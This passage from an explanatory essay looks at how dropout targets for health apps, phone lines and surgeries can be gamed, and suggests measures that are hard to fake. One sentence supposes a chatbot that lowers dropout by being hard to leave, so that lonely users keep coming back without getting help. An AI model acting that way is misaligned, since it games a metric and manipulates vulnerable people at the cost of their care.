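Any dropout target would tempt operators to improve the figure without improving the service. A German app could send a notification every 20 days, and a user who tapped it and closed the app would never count as having dropped out. The average minutes of use per week, which makers also have to report, would make this easier to spot. A phone line could start counting only after the caller had answered the first question, or it could treat every caller who heard an answer as served, much as the US Social Security line does now. A chatbot could cut dropout by being hard to leave, and a lonely person who talks to it every night may not be getting any help.

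The best protection is to count something the operator can't easily fake. For a surgery, this could be the share of callers, counted from the first second of the call, who see a clinician by any route within two weeks. A health authority could take this figure from medical records without relying on the supplier. It would have to adjust for how ill the callers were, or a surgery could improve its score by attracting healthier patients. The American programme linked to TEMPO plans to publish risk-adjusted outcomes of this kind, according to McDermott's *FDA launches TEMPO pilot*.

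Regulators could also require dropout to be "as low as reasonably practicable", a common standard in safety regulation, rather than set a single target. Operators would have to keep reducing it until the next step would cost far more than it was worth. A surgery that could halve its dropout by letting callers press a key for a receptionist would have to do so, even if its rate was already below average.
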